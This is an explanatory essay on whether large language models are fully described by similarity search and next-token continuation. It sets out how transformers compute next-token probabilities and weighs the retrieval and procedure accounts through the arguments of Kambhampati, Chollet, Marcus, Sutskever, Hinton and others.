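# Whether large language models are explained by similarity search and token continuation

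## What the claim says and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every small piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by running such a network repeatedly, adding one piece each time. A common account, the retrieval account, holds that the model finds stored text similar to the prompt and continues it plausibly, and that nothing more is needed to fully describe its output. The rival procedure account holds that training leaves a model with reusable procedures and internal models of its subject matter, and that similarity search does not describe these.

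A cruder version of the retrieval account is popular with the public. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI does when someone asks it a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses their data, reports that 45 per cent chose "looking up the exact answer in a database" and 28 per cent chose guessing the next words from learned patterns. Regular users did no better. Respondents picked from four options, so the figures probably reflect which phrase sounded right more than any settled belief.

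### From a prompt to the next token

Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), the program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Some models have vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more, according to *Fine-Tuned Language Models as Space Systems Controllers* (2025). Common words are usually one token each, and rarer ones are split into several. "Colosseum", for example, is four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for inspecting models. For simplicity, this section treats each of the prompt's five words as one token.

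Each token has a number that selects one vector, called an embedding, from a learned table. The embedding is a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3, a model from 2020) that represents the token in all later calculations. Tokens that appear in similar contexts get embeddings that are close together. The model also adds a vector for the token's position, because word order matters. Selecting an embedding is literally a look-up, but the table has one entry per vocabulary item and contains no sentences.

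The five vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block returns five updated vectors of the same length, and the vector at a given position and layer is a hidden state. A block has two parts:

- Attention moves information between positions. From each hidden state the block computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", it multiplies the query at "is" with the key at each position up to and including its own, scales the results, turns them into weights that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted sum of the values. This is a kind of weighted similarity, though every vector in the comparison comes from the prompt.
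- The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a fixed non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the hidden state.

After the last block, the model uses the final hidden state at "is" to predict what follows. One more matrix converts that vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

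pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The mathematician Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, illustrates the output with a vocabulary of three tokens and the probabilities 0.01, 0.1 and 0.89. The following logits would produce them:

| Token | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Bonn | 2.30 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Berlin | 4.49 | 89 | 0.89 |

The exponentials add up to about 100, and dividing each one by that sum gives the last column, which is the next-token distribution. A token whose logit is 2.3 higher than another's is about ten times as probable, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

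The program then either draws a token at random with these odds, so "Berlin" comes out 89 times in 100, or takes the most likely one. It adds the token to the prompt, runs the network again on all six tokens, and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. Lincroft and colleagues note that each run can use only the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the text in the prompt.

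### Where the weights come from

Pretraining sets the network's weights, which start out random. The program feeds the network enormous amounts of text and checks, at each position, what probability the network gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the loss, which is the sum of −log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) over all positions i. A probability of 0.89 for the right token adds 0.12 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. After each batch of text, the program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Researchers then test the model on text held out of training and often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. The procedure never stores documents for later use, although people may still be able to recover some of the training text from the weights. Williamson offers "a slightly lossy compression of the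 internet" as a useful, if imperfect, picture of a model at this stage.

Post-training turns this raw predictor into an assistant. It begins with examples of instructions and good answers, and much of the rest is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a person, another model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. A pretrained model's distribution estimates how text of the kind it trained on would continue. Reinforcement learning shifts that distribution towards high-scoring answers, which can include continuations that were rare in the original text. Anyone who claims that a present-day assistant continues text plausibly therefore needs to specify which standard of plausibility they mean.

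Chain of thought is the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Every step it writes becomes input for the runs that follow, so the text serves as working space. Reasoning models are trained to do this at length, but *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rightly stresses that they keep the same loop of next-token prediction and differ only in training. The written steps are also an unreliable guide to how the model reaches its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still got accurate answers. A chain of thought is therefore weak evidence for or against the procedure account, whether it looks like logic or pastiche.

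### Three readings of the claim

Both sides accept that language models produce text by continuation, emitting one token after another from a distribution, but very little follows from that. They disagree about how the model arrives at the distribution. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, treats a language model as a fixed rule that maps a context of limited length to a next-token distribution, and uses this to illustrate the view that models are "statistical pattern matchers" rather than genuine reasoners. But a program that worked out each answer by strict logic and then reported it token by token would also be such a rule. Williamson illustrates this with a page from a geometry textbook that breaks off in the middle of a proof. A reader who recognises the style can guess that the missing symbol names a point, but only a reader who follows the geometry can be nearly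 certain which point. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, likewise argue that the slogan "LLMs can only predict next-tokens", on any plausible reading, implies no fundamental limit on cognition.

The claim must be about a search for similar text rather than exact matches. Williamson reports that Google found no page containing the words "tickled an echidna" when he wrote, and most prompts are far longer than three words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 8,000 possible prompts of 8,000 tokens, and people have written almost none of them. The claim's meaning therefore depends on what counts as similar, and people who make it may mean any of three things.

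**The literal reading** is that the model searches stored training text while it answers. This is false of an ordinary language model, which has no database of text to search. Some systems do have one. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) describes a system with a database of 2 trillion tokens, cut into chunks, each stored with the text that followed it in the original document. A separate network turns chunks into vectors. The system finds the stored vectors closest to the vector of the current text (a nearest-neighbour search) and passes the matching entries to the language model. When a chat product searches the web, the surrounding application pastes the results into the prompt, and the model processes them like any other text.

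**The functional reading** is that the model's outputs equal those of a system that does search, whatever happens inside the model. *Beyond the Black Box* (Dalal and Misra, 2024) states this hypothesis formally. Dalal and Misra imagine a table with one row for every possible prompt, each containing the right next-token distribution. In their account, training compresses this table. Given a prompt, the model finds the embeddings "closest" to the prompt's own, combines their distributions, and then updates the result using the prompt as new evidence, as in Bayesian inference. Dalal and Misra prove that nearby embeddings lead to nearby distributions if a blend of two embeddings always maps to the same blend of their two distributions. They assume this condition without deriving it from how transformers work, and they leave the architecture out of their analysis altogether.

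Dalal and Misra work through a prompt whose examples replace a familiar label with a new one. If prior experience counts as 0.3 observations of the old label and 0.01 of the new one, the probability of the new label is 0.032 before any examples, 0.771 after one and 0.909 after three. If both counts are ten times larger, three examples raise it only to 0.508. Dalal and Misra suggest that larger models behave as if they had the smaller counts, which would explain why these models pick up new labels faster. But they chose the counts by hand, so the calculation shows little more than that such behaviour is possible on their account.

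They also gave Llama 3 a few translations from English into a private query language for cricket statistics, followed by a new question about the "highest losing team total". The model wrote the correct query when one of the examples was a near-paraphrase of the question. When they replaced that example with an irrelevant one, the model wrote code for losing the toss instead of losing the match. A search for the closest example would fail in the same way, but any other method would fail too, because the prompt no longer contained the correct code for losing a match.

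**The loose reading** is only that "similarity" and "plausibility" are good words for what a model does. It is hard to object to, since embeddings do place related words together and attention does weigh things by how well they match. The problem is what people infer from it. *Against LLM reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants some truth to phrases such as "just autocomplete" or "just a look-up table" but objects that they imply further claims without stating them, for instance that models only memorise and cannot cope with data unlike their training data. The phrases alone don't show whether those claims are true.

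*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes the plausibility of an explanation, meaning that people find it coherent and understandable, from its faithfulness, meaning that it reflects the computation that took place. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The loose reading is plausible in Sun's sense, and the tests below help assess how faithful the retrieval account is.

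### Three tests for a full description

A full description of a language model must give the same next-token distribution as the model on held-out text. The text must be held out because a look-up table could score well on training text. Agreeing on the most probable token is not enough. Suppose the correct next token is "Berlin", and a description gives "banana", "Bonn" and "Berlin" probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, while the model gives them 0.01, 0.10 and 0.89. Both rank "Berlin" first, but sampling from the description would produce a wrong token 40% of the time, compared with 11% for the model. A standard measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the model's probability and q is the description's. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and is about 0.21 in this example. Equal perplexity would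 not prove a match, because two systems can predict a text equally well on average while making errors in different places.

This test applies most directly to the functional reading, which is the claim that such a match exists. The loose reading includes no probabilities, so nobody can score it until someone turns it into a procedure.

**The no-borrowing test.** The description must achieve its match without using the model's own representations or outputs. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) shows why this matters. It presents a system that stores a vector for each context in a body of text, together with the token that came next. At each step the system looks up the nearest stored contexts, turns their next tokens into a distribution, and mixes this with the distribution of an ordinary language model:

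p = λ·p(neighbours) + (1 − λ)·p(model)

The stored vectors are hidden states of that same trained model. The design is sensible for its aim of better prediction, but using it as evidence that models are nothing but similarity search would be circular for two reasons. If λ were 0.25, three quarters of the final distribution would come directly from the model, and the search itself would use the model's hidden states to measure how similar contexts are. In the extreme case, one could define two contexts as similar whenever the model gives them the same next-token distribution. Nearest-neighbour search would then reproduce the model perfectly wherever the store held a match, without explaining how the model produces those distributions.

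A defender of the retrieval account can reply that "similarity" means the similarity a model learns and encodes in its representations. That is a fair statement of the view, but a full description must then also cover how the model computes those representations, which is almost all that the dozens of layers between the embedding table and the final hidden state do. The test therefore applies to both the functional reading and the loose one, which leaves "similar" undefined.

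A full description of a language model must predict what happens when someone alters its internal state. Researchers usually test this with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrated the method on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with two prompts that stopped just before the name of a city, the first about where the Eiffel Tower stands and the second about the Colosseum. Without patching, the model completed the second prompt with "Rome". They then replaced the layer-20 hidden state at the last token of "Colosseum" in the second run with the layer-20 state at "Tower" from the first. The model now answered "Paris", although the prompt still named the Colosseum.

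This result does not favour either account. The transplanted state may work as a search key that retrieves text about the Eiffel Tower, or it may record which landmark is under discussion, which later layers then use to work out the city. The result also comes from a single patch on one pair of prompts, and Lincroft and colleagues caution that it does not show that the information is only in that place. To pass the test, an account must let us predict which changes at which layers will alter the answer, and how, across many prompts.

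This test applies to the literal reading, because a search through stored text would be a component that one could find and disable. It also applies to the loose reading when someone offers it as an account of what happens inside the model. It does not apply to the functional reading, which concerns only outputs. But anyone who rejects the test for that reason must give up the claim that nothing more is going on, because even a perfect match in outputs would describe the model's behaviour without explaining it. The same distinction between describing and explaining is needed in studies of n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of short word sequences.

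## The case that models retrieve and continue

Researchers who defend the retrieval account start from the training objective, arguing that a network could do much of its next-token prediction by reproducing the patterns of similar passages. They rarely mean that the model searches a store of documents. The account is also simple, since one mechanism explains both the fluent answers and the fluent mistakes. Suppose someone asks for the publications of an obscure chemist. The training text may contain three sentences about her and a million publication lists by other people, so a system that continues similar text will write a list in the right format with the wrong titles.

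Errors on rare inputs favour retrieval when the model's answer shifts towards the one that would be right for a similar but more common input. Other errors on rare inputs are weaker evidence, because anything that learns from examples does worse where examples are few, so the procedure account predicts them too.

### Kambhampati's approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, works on automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions leading to a goal. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". He had made most of the argument a year earlier in a column for *Communications of the ACM*.

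He defines a language model as a system that predicts the n-th token from the n−1 tokens before it, which makes GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, "roughly a 3001-gram model". An ordinary n-gram model works from counts, but counts of 3,001-token runs would be useless because almost every such run occurs once or never. The label correctly describes the model's input and output, but only the words "on steroids" refer to how the model gets from one to the other.

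A database returns a stored record exactly, while a language model rebuilds a completion word by word from probabilities. Kambhampati calls this "universal approximate retrieval". The model is not guaranteed to reproduce even an answer that was in its training text, and it naturally mixes material from different places. He thinks this mixing explains both the creativity of language models and their hallucinations.

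He then argues that principled reasoning often requires a computationally hard search through possibilities, and that nothing in how people train or use these models suggests they can do such a search. The architecture lends this some support, because a transformer uses the same number of layers for each new token, whether the problem is easy or hard.

He says correct answers do not refute him, because a system may have seen the question before. His example is the job-interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have revealed something about the first candidates who heard it but now mostly reveals who has studied lists of interview questions. A fair test must therefore make retrieval harder without changing the problem. His group did this by renaming the actions and objects in planning problems. GPT-4 solved about 30 per cent of block-stacking problems with the usual names,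 and its accuracy fell sharply when the names were changed.

Kambhampati also rejects the usual remedies:

- Further training on planning problems may improve a model's guesses, but he thinks it only turns planning into another memory task.
- A person who keeps prompting until the plan is right may be supplying the answer. He compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.
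- Asking the model to criticise its own plan made results worse in two studies from his laboratory, because the models rejected correct solutions and accepted faulty ones.

He adds that many published claims of planning ability confuse knowledge about planning with a plan that works. A model can list the usual stages of a wedding, and the list can look complete even if two of the steps turn out to conflict when someone tries to carry them out. He proposes letting the model suggest plans and having a separate program check them.

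The renaming test is the best part of this argument because it could have come out the other way. The inference from the training objective is much weaker, since the objective determines what training rewards but not how a network produces the rewarded output. The problem with the reply about further training is that if every success after training counts as memory, no trained system could ever show that it plans. Kambhampati needs some way to tell a memorised answer from a learned method, and renaming is the only one he offers.

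He also sets a high standard for reasoning, counting a shortcut only if the system can establish from first principles that it is correct. In the 2023 column he asked whether models "can actually do reasoning", and in the 2024 version of the sentence he asked about "principled reasoning". A model could fail that test and still run a useful procedure that works most of the time. So even if his argument is correct, much of the procedure account could still be true.

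### Chollet's store of programs

François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network library, thinks of a model as a store of programs more than a store of text. His *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023) begins with word2vec, a 2013 system that learned a vector for each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" thus works as a small function that turns male nouns into female ones. Chollet suggests that large language models contain millions of far more complex functions of this kind, which he calls vector programs.

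A prompt then works as a query. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite ... in the style of" select a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. The store is continuous, so a rephrased request picks out a nearby point and a slightly different program. Points between two familiar programs can also give useful results, so the model can produce more than training put in, although some of these results are false or meaningless.

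Chollet argues that models retrieve and continue text because they are sensitive to wording. If a model understood the request, he argues, it would not matter whether the prompt used "rewrite" or "rephrase". That inference seems hasty, since people also respond differently to two phrasings of one question. But he calls the database picture "only a mental model" and advises readers to keep several others in mind.

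Chollet's version differs greatly from Kambhampati's because the model can retrieve a procedure, such as a function that turns any poem into a Shakespearean one, rather than a piece of text. Applying that function to a newly written poem does not obviously amount to continuing something similar. Chollet therefore accepts that models hold reusable procedures, which is half of what the procedure account claims. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he denied that a model working by this "memorize, fetch, apply" method can combine its programs into a new one when given a new kind of task.

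### Parrots and training distributions

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper mostly about the costs and social harms of ever larger models. They describe a language model as stitching together sequences of linguistic form from its training data, guided by probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that the training data contain only form, and that meaning depends on something outside the text, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. Readers habitually assume an intention behind fluent writing, even when there was none.

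The argument about meaning does not support the prediction that models will fail at some task, though people often quote the phrase that way. A system with no grasp of meaning could in principle produce correct proofs if it had learned rich enough patterns of form. The word "stitching" implies a separate and more testable claim, that outputs are pieced together from sequences the model has already seen.

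Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, argues that they generalise within their training distribution (the range of data they learned from) but tend to break down outside it. He hardly mentions retrieval in making this argument. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he traces it to his 1998 work on much simpler networks. In a 1999 experiment, he found that seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that the standard networks of the time could not.

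In 2025 Marcus extended the argument to reasoning models, after researchers at Apple reported that these models failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, one moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus calls the failure embarrassing because programs that solve the puzzle are freely available on the web. But the example fits his argument poorly, because the method is well represented in the training text, and Apple's Iman Mirzadeh told him that supplying the algorithm in the prompt did not help either. Eight discs need at least 255 moves, so the models may fail because they cannot carry out a known method reliably for that long. Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, but replies that machines ought to do better. That is a fair demand to make of a product, but it is little evidence of how the model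 works.

### What each version predicts

None of the four versions involves the literal reading. Beyond that they commit their holders to quite different things.

| Version | What it predicts that the procedure account would not | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Kambhampati | New names for the parts of a problem ruin performance, though its logic is unchanged | Functional |
| Chollet | The model applies familiar operations to new inputs but fails when a task needs a new combination of them | Loose, by his own description; functional where he predicts failure |
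| Stochastic parrot | If "stitching" is literal, outputs break down into sequences from the training text; the claim about meaning predicts nothing about outputs | Loose on meaning, functional on stitching |
| Marcus | A rule that works on familiar cases breaks down on unfamiliar ones | None of the three |

A model might learn real procedures that hold only over a limited range, and it would then fail just as Marcus expects. His argument therefore identifies a limit on models but not the mechanism behind it.

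These predictions are also weaker tests than they appear. People find logic problems harder when the words are unfamiliar, so a drop in performance after renaming does not prove that a system lacks a procedure. Kambhampati compares models with conventional planning programs, which ignore names altogether, and few human planners would match them. Marcus's prediction can be tested only if someone states in advance what lies outside the training distribution. Otherwise, one can classify every success as inside it and every failure as outside. Stating this in advance is difficult for a model trained on much of the public web and then on large numbers of synthetic problems.

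None of these writers supplies a similarity measure that would yield numerical predictions. Their versions therefore cannot yet be tested against the model's next-token distribution on held-out text, which is the first test of a full description.

### Replies to reasoning models

All four versions took shape before companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to write out long solutions. When an automatic checker marks the answers, the training signal depends on whether an answer is correct, not only on whether the text resembles human writing. The 2021 comparison to a parrot did not include such a signal. It is debatable whether this gives the model any access to meaning, but the model no longer learns from "form alone".

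Kambhampati kept his term but changed much of what it covers. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that reasoning models improved significantly on planning problems that had defeated earlier models. They attribute the gain to training in which a program checks the model's answers to synthetic problems, a process they say amounts to "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". On this account, the checking that Kambhampati once wanted to do outside the model shapes the model's guesses before it makes them.

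They doubt that the text a model writes before its answer is reasoning. They suggest, as a speculative direction, treating it as an addition to the prompt. For a task T there may be some extra text A such that

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

and training teaches the model to produce such text. Nothing in the inequality requires A to make sense to a reader. In support, they cite models trained on the step-by-step records of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. The models wrote records in the right format, many of which contained steps that A* would not allow, and still sometimes reached the right answer. This adds to the evidence that written steps are an unreliable guide to the computation, but a model could still follow a sound procedure internally while writing nonsense.

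In a message that Marcus quotes, Kambhampati wrote that he thinks of these models as "learning to approximate the unfolding of an algorithm over increasing inference lengths". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) reported that his working hypothesis was still approximate retrieval, which he now placed "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He thought that most of the time the models probably do not learn the underlying algorithm. This is a real concession from his 2024 position, when he saw no compelling reason to believe that language models reason or plan at all, and his argument gave no grounds to expect even an approximate algorithm that holds up over longer and longer inference.

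Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this view. He told the same magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would", and that Apple's results came from a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 do not have. Outsiders can do little to check the first claim. For its 2026 proof on the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in geometry, OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought but not the original.

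Marcus maintained in 2025 that reasoning models still fail to reason reliably beyond their training distribution. Later that year, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine quotes Marcus and Ernest Davis as saying this is so hard that successful mathematicians may keep such a medal on their CVs for life. Because Olympiad problems are designed to be new, Marcus could keep his argument only by counting the type of problem as familiar even though each problem is not. Whether that is justified depends on where one draws the boundary of the training distribution.

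Chollet revised his view the most, after OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on his ARC-AGI-1 test in December 2024. GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent on the test, a set of puzzles that each follow a different rule. Chollet wrote for ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", which he described as the inability to recombine knowledge while answering. He speculated, and acknowledged that he was speculating, that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, each one a program in ordinary language, and keeps those that another model rates highly. A few weeks later, in a post reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he wrote that a system that passes the test has "non-zero fluid intelligence" and more than "pure memorized skill".

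From then on, Chollet mainly criticized pretraining. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) described the main theme of the 2025 competition as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate program for a single task.

In March 2026 he partly returned to his earlier view. He said in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that current models fail at ARC-AGI-3's video games, which come without instructions, "because they are reliant on memorization and retrieval". He gave them a "very low ability" to recombine knowledge at test time and blamed "the way the entire paradigm works". This does not strictly contradict what he wrote about o3, since "very low" is not zero, but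 it is hard to reconcile with o3 having fixed the limitation. The scores at the time supported him. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* puts both models below half a per cent.

In September, ARC-AGI-3 scores stopped supporting Chollet's view that models fetch stored programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software for connecting a model to the games, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved more of its working state between moves. Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models" and wrote their mechanics as logical rules. In March, Chollet had said that a solver would need to build a causal model step by step, and that it should not have trained on millions of games. A score cannot show whether Astra met that second condition. If it did, then by Chollet's own criterion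 it was doing more than fetching stored programs.

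## The case that models learn procedures, and the case that both descriptions hold

Defenders of the procedure account agree with Kambhampati that training rewards a network for predicting the next token, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that predicting text well enough requires a model of whatever the text is about. Other critics of the retrieval account accept that "it retrieves and continues" may be true of a language model, but think this description rules out much less than people suppose.

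### The argument from prediction

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known example in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 was released. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript of his conversation with Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, he imagines a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces the culprit's name, which the model has to predict. Familiarity with detective novels narrows the answer to the characters in the book, but a reader has to follow the clues to do much better.

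Sutskever puts the general claim in terms of compression. A program that predicts text can also compress it, because tokens it assigns a high probability take fewer bits to store, so a lower loss means a smaller file. He thinks a network that compresses text very well must have learned whatever produced the regularities in it, since text is "a projection of the world". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that good prediction means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". His confidence came partly from an early OpenAI project in which researchers trained a small network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one unit came to track whether the review was favourable.

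Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, makes the same argument in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. He concedes that a big table of phrases would predict the next word moderately well, since "chips" often follows "fish and", but says "the only way" to predict it really well is to understand what the person is saying. When the next word begins the answer to a question, a system that has not understood the question will predict badly. In 2026, Williamson likewise concluded from his unfinished geometry proof that a very good predictor "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

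The word "understanding" causes trouble here. In a talk that Stanford eCorner (2023) published, Sutskever called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding". If that is a definition, good predictors understand by definition, and the argument tells us nothing about what happens inside them. The more interesting version is a claim about causes:

1. Training pushes a network towards low loss on a huge variety of text.
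2. Some tokens depend on the facts of the case, such as who committed the crime, and the loss on them stays high until the network gets those facts right.
3. The only affordable way to get them right in new text is to work them out.
4. A network with a low enough loss therefore works them out.

### Whether a cheaper route exists

The argument depends almost entirely on the third step, which Hinton states but does not defend. Without the word "affordable" that step would be false, because Dalal and Misra's imaginary table, with a row for every possible prompt, would have the lowest possible loss without working anything out. No network could hold that table, and Hinton points out that the largest models must compress what they learn from trillions of examples into about a trillion connections. But a network that can't store the table may still be able to use a shortcut instead of finding a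 real solution. Given the detective novel, it might favour a prominent character whom nobody suspects, which would beat guessing without using any clues.

In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) objects by describing his own working habits. In research meetings, he writes, someone describes a problem, it reminds him of a related one, and he talks about that. His colleagues often find this useful, although he understands their problem only shallowly. Sometimes he has to stop and think hard, which feels to him like a different activity. He thinks Hinton may have overlooked how much shallow association can accomplish because Hinton does so little of it himself.

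This is only introspection, and Gelman says he is not arguing that AI cannot think. A commenter on his post makes the logical point better, asking how Hinton knows that understanding is the only way to predict well. One could equally assume that ChatGPT does not understand, observe that it predicts very well, and conclude that understanding is unnecessary. The commenter considers that assumption about as strong or weak as Hinton's. Another commenter recalls the psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's theory that people learn by condensing chains of reasoning into quick associations. If he was right, Gelman's shallow replies draw on years of hard thinking, and shortcuts are harder to distinguish from procedures than either Gelman or Hinton assumes.

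The training pressure on hard tokens may also be weak, because the loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is like the culprit's name, and a network that uses shortcuts gives the right name a probability of 0.05 where a good detective would give it 0.9. Learning to solve the crimes would reduce the loss on those tokens by 2.9, but the average loss by only 0.003. Training can usually reduce the average loss more by improving other predictions first.

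Defenders can reply that the larger savings eventually run out. Researchers have found that the loss falls predictably as models grow, and Williamson gives the usual formula:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with perfect probabilities, because text is partly unpredictable. The argument from prediction is strongest for a model close to L∞, where the remaining reductions in loss are mostly hard to achieve. But the formula gives only the total loss, so we cannot use it to determine which tokens a particular model has learned to predict, or how.

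The third step is also more believable for some subjects than for others. Genre conventions help solve fictional murders but don't help multiply two large numbers, and the products of similar-looking numbers help only with the first digit or two. It therefore makes more sense to ask about one ability at a time, as researchers do when they look inside models for the state of an Othello board or the carried digit in a sum.

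Sutskever has since become more guarded. In a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. His remark suggests that the models of the time still relied on shortcuts in many places where a person would not, but it does not contradict the argument, which concerns sufficiently good prediction.

### The redescription fallacy

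Even if every step inside a model were a similarity search, the model could still have learned a procedure. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) describe what they call the "Redescription Fallacy", the mistake of arguing that a system cannot have some capacity because its operations can be described in simpler terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is a collection of neurons firing. The argument is valid only with evidence that a system fitting the simpler description cannot have the capacity.

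Pointing out the fallacy does not show that models have any particular capacity, and Millière and Buckner do not claim that it does. They recommend starting from the null hypothesis that language models are Blockheads and running experiments that could refute it. Blockhead is a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses like an adult by looking up replies that a large team wrote in advance. Most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent, however good its replies, because of how it produces them. Millière and Buckner take the hypothesis seriously partly because deep networks can memorise the answers to millions of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to learn. They think models can also blend patterns from their training text flexibly enough to produce something new.

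They add that knowing a model's architecture, training objective, size and data is often not enough to settle such questions, and that researchers must also study how trained models behave and what happens inside them. This seems right, and it counts equally against Hinton's "only way" and "just autocomplete", because both are claims about what the trained network must be like, inferred from its training objective.

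How much the fallacy weakens the retrieval account depends on how precisely someone describes the search. A search over a table of phrases cannot multiply in general, because the table cannot give the product of two numbers that never appeared together. But a language model is not a table of phrases. Calling it a search over learned vectors with thousands of dimensions does not rule out that it carries out procedures, because nobody has shown that such a search cannot. Kambhampati's phrase "n-gram models on steroids" has the same problem, but his renaming test avoids it by offering evidence of what models fail to do.

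### What continuation can compute

The word "continuation" rules out even less than "search". In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) studies predictors far simpler than a transformer, such as linear ones. A linear predictor scores each candidate token with a weighted sum of the numbers representing the text so far and picks the highest-scoring token.

Such a predictor cannot even compute exclusive-or in a single step. Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the predictor outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Correct outputs for (1,0) and (0,1) require w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0, and a correct output for (0,0) requires b < 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b > 0, so the predictor wrongly outputs 1 for (1,1).

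With one extra token the problem disappears. The predictor first writes a token z, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and then uses z as part of its input:

| x₁, x₂ | First token z: 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 | Answer: 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2z ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both steps are linear. The extra power comes from selecting one token and then using it as input to the next step. Malach extends this to any function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute efficiently. Simple threshold steps like those in the table are enough to build every such function, with one token for each step. He proves that for each function there is a dataset from which a linear next-token predictor will learn to approximate it.

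The main drawback is that the training text must spell out the intermediate steps. Malach calls the number of tokens these steps require the length complexity of a problem. His main example is parity, the task of saying whether the sum of an unknown subset of n bits is odd or even. Standard training methods can need a number of training steps that grows like 2ⁿ when the examples contain only inputs and answers. A linear predictor can learn the task efficiently if the examples also include intermediate tokens, whose number grows only like log n.

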